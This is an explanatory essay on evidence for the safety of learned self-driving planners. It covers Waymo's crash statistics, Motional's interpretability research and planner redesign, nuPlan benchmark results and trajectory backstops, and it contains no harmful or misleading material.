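In 2019 the RAND distance was hopelessly out of reach. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in five American metropolitan areas. That is about twenty times Iagnemma's figure for the whole industry. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
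|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

In a statement of 24 September 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal", which is fair for injuries. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo had about three. The company adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

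The total falls just short of 275 million miles, but passing that mark will not complete the RAND test, which also requires that nobody dies. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. At the national rate RAND used, about three deaths would be expected over this distance. It is also hard to decide which deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas that August in which another car struck the man first. Counting it would end a run without deaths, even though it is little evidence of how the Waymo was driving.

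The comparison also covers only surface streets, and analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a recall after several Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Iagnemma had this kind of unusual situation in mind, and it occurred despite a low average crash rate.

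His question about changing software applies directly to the 271.3 million miles, because they combine many releases. Waymo defends pooling them by saying that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics and that most of them are recent. It also assesses each new release against set criteria before the cars use it. The pooled record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's approval process has worked so far, but weaker evidence about the newest release.

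How much weaker depends on the type of crash. Waymo's fleet now drives millions of miles a week. Over five million miles, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes and Waymo, at its average rate, would have about three. The company would therefore soon notice if a release had become as dangerous as a human driver, but only from crashes on public roads. It could not detect a similar rise in deaths as quickly.

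Some failures don't appear in crash figures. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and the company recalled the software in December 2025 to fix the fault. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the update. The fleet was growing, so the count alone doesn't show that the rate stayed the same.

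Waymo's cars combine a large learned driving model with a separate check on the trajectories, so their results do not show that Iagnemma was wrong to reject a single black box. The results do show that a company can gather strong evidence, at least for injuries, about a system that uses a great deal of learning. Iagnemma had good reason to doubt that in 2019.

### Explaining a learned planner

Crash statistics would do little to persuade the jury. In the Affectiva interview, Iagnemma had also wanted cars to explain their maneuvers to passengers. If a car swerved within its lane, a display could show that it had avoided an animal. With a learned planner, it is hard to know whether such an explanation is true.

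Researchers at Motional and MIT published one approach in *Nature* in September 2026, after Iagnemma had left the chief executive's job. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, which sits in the middle of a learned planner and converts the planner's internal signals into concepts people understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The last stage of the planner has to use those concepts to choose the trajectory, so the explanation is part of the decision, whereas a description written afterwards might only sound plausible. The team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples.

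*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that driving performance changed by less than 1 per cent, and describes two cases from tests with an experimental Motional planner. In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

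In the other, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist. CW-Net indicated that it had not. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and emergency braking stopped the car when it got too close. This is small but direct evidence for Iagnemma's cage, because a separate system caught the learned planner's failure. It also shows a risk in the arrangement. The car seemed to the driver to be handling cyclists well, and a team that counted only collisions could have kept trusting a planner that ignored cyclists.

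CW-Net gives a jury part of what Iagnemma asked for. An engineer could testify that the car braked because its planner registered a stopped vehicle, and could show that this signal determined the trajectory. To explain why the planner registered a vehicle on an empty road, the engineer would have to look for an answer in the training data and the network layers before CW-Net, which are as hard to read as they were in 2016.

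## 2020 to 2026: Motional and the industry adopt large learned driving models

Iagnemma ran Motional from 2020 until September 2024, while much of the industry was moving from written driving rules to large learned models. There is little record of what he thought about that change while he was in charge. In a written interview, *Motional to begin robotaxi dispatch next year*, Do (2022) asked him about Motional's technical strengths and about growing scepticism towards the field. Iagnemma answered that Motional had been testing cars with nobody at the wheel since early 2021, that "we've proven the technology is possible", and that the conversation now had to turn to scale, which required a cheaper product. He planned to open a public driverless service in Las Vegas in 2023. He did not mention how the car made its decisions in either answer.

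The service did not open in 2023. In May 2024 Motional (2024) announced that it was cutting staff, giving less priority to near-term commercial service and concentrating on the "continued development and generalization" of its technology. The announcement is unsigned, but Iagnemma evidently wrote it. Generalization means driving well in places and situations that engineers did not specifically prepare for. In 2019 he had told his MIT audience that engineers could take a rulebook from Las Vegas to Singapore by reassigning and reordering its rules. Five years later Motional was still working on generalization. This is only weak evidence against his 2019 claim, because driving in a new city also depends on perception and prediction, which a rulebook does not cover.

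That September, Motional announced that he was moving to an advisory role. Laura Major, the chief technology officer since the company's founding, took over as interim chief executive, and Motional (2025) confirmed her in the post the following June. It is unclear exactly when the company decided to replace its rules. Hyundai Motor Group's *Motional's Las Vegas Robotaxi Pilot* dates the start of the move to 2024, and Iagnemma was chief executive for most of that year. But Major counts the redesign among her own achievements, and Motional published its main accounts of it after he had left. They don't show whether he chose or opposed the new design.

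### A planner that learns to rank

Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, an engineering article on Motional's website, describes the first version of the new planner. It works in four steps:

1. A model called PredictNet, which Motional had built to predict what other road users will do, turns the scene into a long list of numbers. PredictNet is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it learns how each road user's movements bear on everyone else's.
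2. PredictNet proposes a small but varied set of trajectories for the car.
3. A conventional optimiser adds more candidates, to cover the possible manoeuvres more finely.
4. A second model, the ranker, scores all the candidates for safety, comfort and resemblance to human driving.

nuTonomy's planner also scored many candidates, but by ranked rules, so no gain in comfort could make up for a worse score on collisions. Engineers train the ranker on several objectives together, which usually means adding them up with weights.

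To return to the double-parked car with invented figures, suppose training gives a penalty of 1 point for each second of delay and 2,000 points for a collision. Waiting six seconds then has a penalty of 6 points, and overtaking with a one-in-a-thousand risk of collision has an expected penalty of 2, so the ranker learns to overtake. If the collision penalty is 10,000 points, the expected penalty for overtaking is 10, and the car waits. These penalty weights keep the car from waiting forever over a tiny risk, as they could in nuTonomy's design, but after training nobody can read them out of the network to confirm that the ranker applies them.

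Motional also had to teach the planner to recover from its own mistakes. Nvidia had done this for its own system in 2016 with shifted camera images. Motional instead simulates several steps of driving during training, so the model has to correct the results of its earlier choices. A naive implementation multiplies the computation required more than tenfold. Hu reports that a purpose-built distributed training system cut the computation by a factor of more than eight.

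The team then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out behaviour in simulation and training strengthens whatever scores well on safety, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. Engineers therefore still write rules, but they now use them to train the planner. In nuTonomy's design, the software used the rules to choose between trajectories as the car drove. A learned planner may have learned the same rules well or badly, so engineers have to test it to find out.

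Hu calls the planner a step towards a "fully end-to-end ML-based AV system". This first version combines prediction and planning but still depends on perception for its description of the road. Hu mentions no separate check on the ranker's choice, and the optimiser in step 3 can add candidates but not reject them.

### The case for learning the whole task

Hu makes four complaints about the old pipeline, and together they are a serious argument against the kind of system Iagnemma built.

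One problem is that information gets lost between modules. In the left turn at the green light, the perception module might send the planner the position of a pedestrian standing at the kerb and a speed of zero. The camera may also have caught that she is looking at her phone or has one foot on the road, but the planner won't receive that information if the interface has no field for it. An engineer can add the field, but has to think of it first. When a company trains the stages together, training determines what passes between them.

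Errors also build up along the pipeline. The oncoming car was 60 metres from the junction and travelling at 15 metres per second, so it would arrive in four seconds. If perception puts the distance 5 per cent too high and the speed 5 per cent too low, the planner calculates 63 / 14.25 = 4.4 seconds, almost half a second too long. A jointly trained planner can learn how much to trust such estimates, while a rule-based planner can allow for uncertainty only in ways an engineer has chosen.

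Hu's other two complaints are about the rules. As their number grows, they conflict unexpectedly and become hard to debug, and they capture little of the experience that human drivers rely on. Frazzoli and Iagnemma had said much the same about if-then code, and rulebooks were meant to solve these problems. Hu does not say whether the planner Motional was replacing still used a rulebook, so his complaints can't be taken as criticism of nuTonomy's design in particular.

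In 2025, Balajee Kannan, Motional's vice-president of autonomy, illustrated the difference between rule-based and learned planners for Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, with the example of a car that needs to turn left at a light where traffic has backed up. A rule-based planner keeps trying to change lanes in the same short stretch before the junction, and gets stuck if other cars have filled it. A learned planner can learn from human driving to move over early when the cars ahead do. Kannan added that such habits carry over from Las Vegas to Pittsburgh or London, with local differences.

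In principle, a planner using the old rules would also choose the early lane change if it looked far enough ahead and predicted that the queue would still be there. But an engineer would have to notice the problem, lengthen the horizon or improve the prediction, and then test the change, and city driving involves thousands of such habits. The argument for learning is strongest for these ordinary interactions in traffic, which no rule book describes. It is weaker for the rare emergencies that worried Iagnemma most, because there are few human examples to learn from.

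### A rule-based planner wins on Motional's benchmark

Motional had built one of the main tests of such claims. In 2021, under Iagnemma, it released nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. An open-loop test compares the planner's trajectory with the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the planner's decisions, and the planner must respond to the results.

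In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner and colleagues tested a simple rule-based planner that follows the centre of the lane and keeps its distance using a standard car-following formula. It generates 15 candidate trajectories from five target speeds and three sideways offsets, simulates each for a few seconds, and picks the one with the best score. In closed-loop driving, it scored 93 out of 100 when the other traffic replayed its recorded movements and 92 when the traffic reacted. A simple learned planner by the same team scored 50 and 54. In the open-loop test, which measures how closely a planner matches human trajectories, the learned planner scored 86 and the rule-based planner 42. Close imitation of human trajectories was therefore a poor guide to driving well, which supports Iagnemma's warning that approximating good driving does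 not establish safety.

The rule-based planner's lead did not last. In 2025 Zheng and colleagues published Diffusion Planner, a learned planner that scored about 90 on the same scenes with replayed traffic, against 93 for the rule-based planner. On a harder selection of scenes, it led 76 to 65 with replayed traffic but trailed when the other traffic reacted. The team also added a step that makes slight variations of the network's trajectory, scores them with written criteria and picks the best. With this step, Diffusion Planner scored 94 on the original scenes and beat the rule-based planner on the harder ones with either kind of traffic.

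These results favour combining the two methods, but they don't test Hu's first complaint. nuPlan gives every planner a finished list of the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, which already leaves out the information that an interface would discard. A planner that could have used that information therefore gains no advantage.

### Large Driving Models and their backstops

In *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models*, Major (2025) described Motional's wider plan, as of July 2025, to replace many small, specialised models with a few "large driving models" trained on a great deal of driving data. Each specialised model needs its own data, evaluation and fixes whenever the company enters a new city, and often its own team. Major expected fewer, larger models to reduce this work.

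Major also rejected the pure end-to-end approach. She wrote that on its own it can produce a solution that is 80 to 90 per cent good, "maybe even 95%", but "that's not good enough to remove a driver". She did not say what the percentages measure. Part of her reason was that engineers cannot see enough of what happens inside such a system, which was also Iagnemma's objection in 2016.

Iagnemma made a similar remark about warehouse robots a month later, in Heidrick & Struggles' *Evolving talent needs in the robotics sector* (2025). He said it was fairly easy to build a robot that does 90 per cent of a task, but that getting to 95, 99 and then 99.5 per cent became "harder and harder still". His answer was to leave some of the difficult cases to people working alongside the robots. A driverless taxi can rely on people much less, although remote staff can help once it has stopped.

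Major's answer was to combine the learned models with "tried and true safety backstops". The phrase appears again in the 2026 interview *Laura Major, President and CEO of Motional*, from Hyundai Motor Group, but she doesn't explain in either place what the backstops do. The emergency braking that stopped the car for a cyclist in the tests with MIT may be one of them. More importantly, the phrase doesn't make clear whether the backstops in the commercial cars check every trajectory or only brake at the last moment.

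Accounts of how much the system learns also differ. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) describes one end-to-end system that handles everything from sensing to steering. In January, Major had placed Motional "somewhere in the middle" between specialised models and a fully end-to-end system, according to Tech Brew's *Hyundai-backed AV company Motional gets back on the road* (2026). That same month, Hyundai's *How Motional's Robotaxi is Making Driverless Vehicles a Safe, Reliable and Accessible* (2026) described a transition still under way, with large driving models as the eventual goal. Major's description is safer to rely on because she runs the company.

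Major told Tech Brew that if traffic lights look different in the next city, "you just collect some data, train the model", and the car can operate there safely. Retraining the model raises Iagnemma's 2019 question about revalidating changed software, and Major seems well aware of it. She told Hyundai that Motional was writing more detailed test scenarios and criteria because validation becomes more important as end-to-end development advances.

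### Who checks the model elsewhere

A driving system described as "end-to-end" may or may not have a separate check on the model's output before the car acts on it. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, used the term in early 2025 for the system her company was working towards, Tech Brew reported. But Waymo's cars do have a separate check on the trajectories that the learned model produces.

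Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, published an explicit check in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, t is the follower's reaction time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b₁ is the braking it can be relied on to apply, and b₂ is the hardest the leader might brake. Let both cars travel at 15 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 6 metres per second squared. The gap comes to 21 metres. The formula works the same way whether engineers wrote the planner or trained it, so it could serve as the outer system in Iagnemma's design, though it depends on assumptions and perception just as the simpler braking check does.

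Tesla also uses end-to-end learning, and Tech Brew calls its approach more controversial because it leaves out some of the redundancies that competitors have. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Wayve, a British company known for end-to-end driving, runs a trial with Uber in London with a licensed driver still in every car. A person can therefore overrule Wayve's model. Neither fact shows whether software also checks the planned trajectory in Tesla's or Wayve's cars.

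### Las Vegas, December 2026

Motional returned to public service with its new system in stages. Major (2026) reported in *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas* that the company gave employees supervised rides in late 2025 and was testing without anyone in the driver's seat by February 2026. The cars returned to the Uber app on 13 March with safety drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Hyundai-Backed Motional Relaunch Robotaxi Service in Vegas* (2026).

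On 2 December 2026 Motional removed the safety drivers and opened its first driverless commercial service, almost three years after the date Iagnemma had given. Dnistran reports in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* that the service began with a handful of cars, which run from noon to 10 p.m. and serve the Strip, downtown and some shopping districts. Motional told him it wants hundreds of cars in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of the month, some of them for testing.

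The evidence for the cars' safety comes mostly from Motional. Its *Safety Philosophy* says that before the launch, the team completed a multi-year safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. The evidence came from closed-course testing, simulation and supervised driving. Motional also says that TÜV SÜD, an independent assessor, confirmed that the safety case conforms to an industry standard. Iagnemma expected companies to build this sort of combined argument, but readers can't judge how strong Motional's is without seeing it.

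Hyundai Motor Group adds that Motional had driven more than two million autonomous miles without an at-fault crash. Under RAND's formula, showing that a fleet matches human drivers takes 1.6 million miles without a reported crash of any kind. Motional's record doesn't meet that standard, because it leaves out crashes that Motional blames on others, safety drivers were there to prevent some of the rest, and many of the miles presumably date from before the company rebuilt its software. Motional therefore has to start a new count for the driverless service. At an average of ten miles an hour for ten hours a day, ten cars would need more than four years to drive 1.6 million miles, while 300 cars would need less than two months.

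### Iagnemma at the MIT Mobility Forum

Iagnemma returned to the subject of driverless cars in a talk at the MIT Mobility Forum in April 2026. According to a machine-generated summary, he ranked the dispute over end-to-end systems and deterministic layers (fixed, rule-based software around a learned model) below partnerships, regulation and financing. Such a summary may misrepresent a speaker's emphasis, so it is weak evidence for his exact view. The ranking does fit his experience at Motional, which said in its May 2024 announcement that driverless cars would arrive when the technology had evolved and, "just as importantly", when the business case was clear. He could think that money and regulation now hold the industry back more than software design does and still refuse to trust a single network that nobody can validate. The summary gives no sign that he withdrew that objection.
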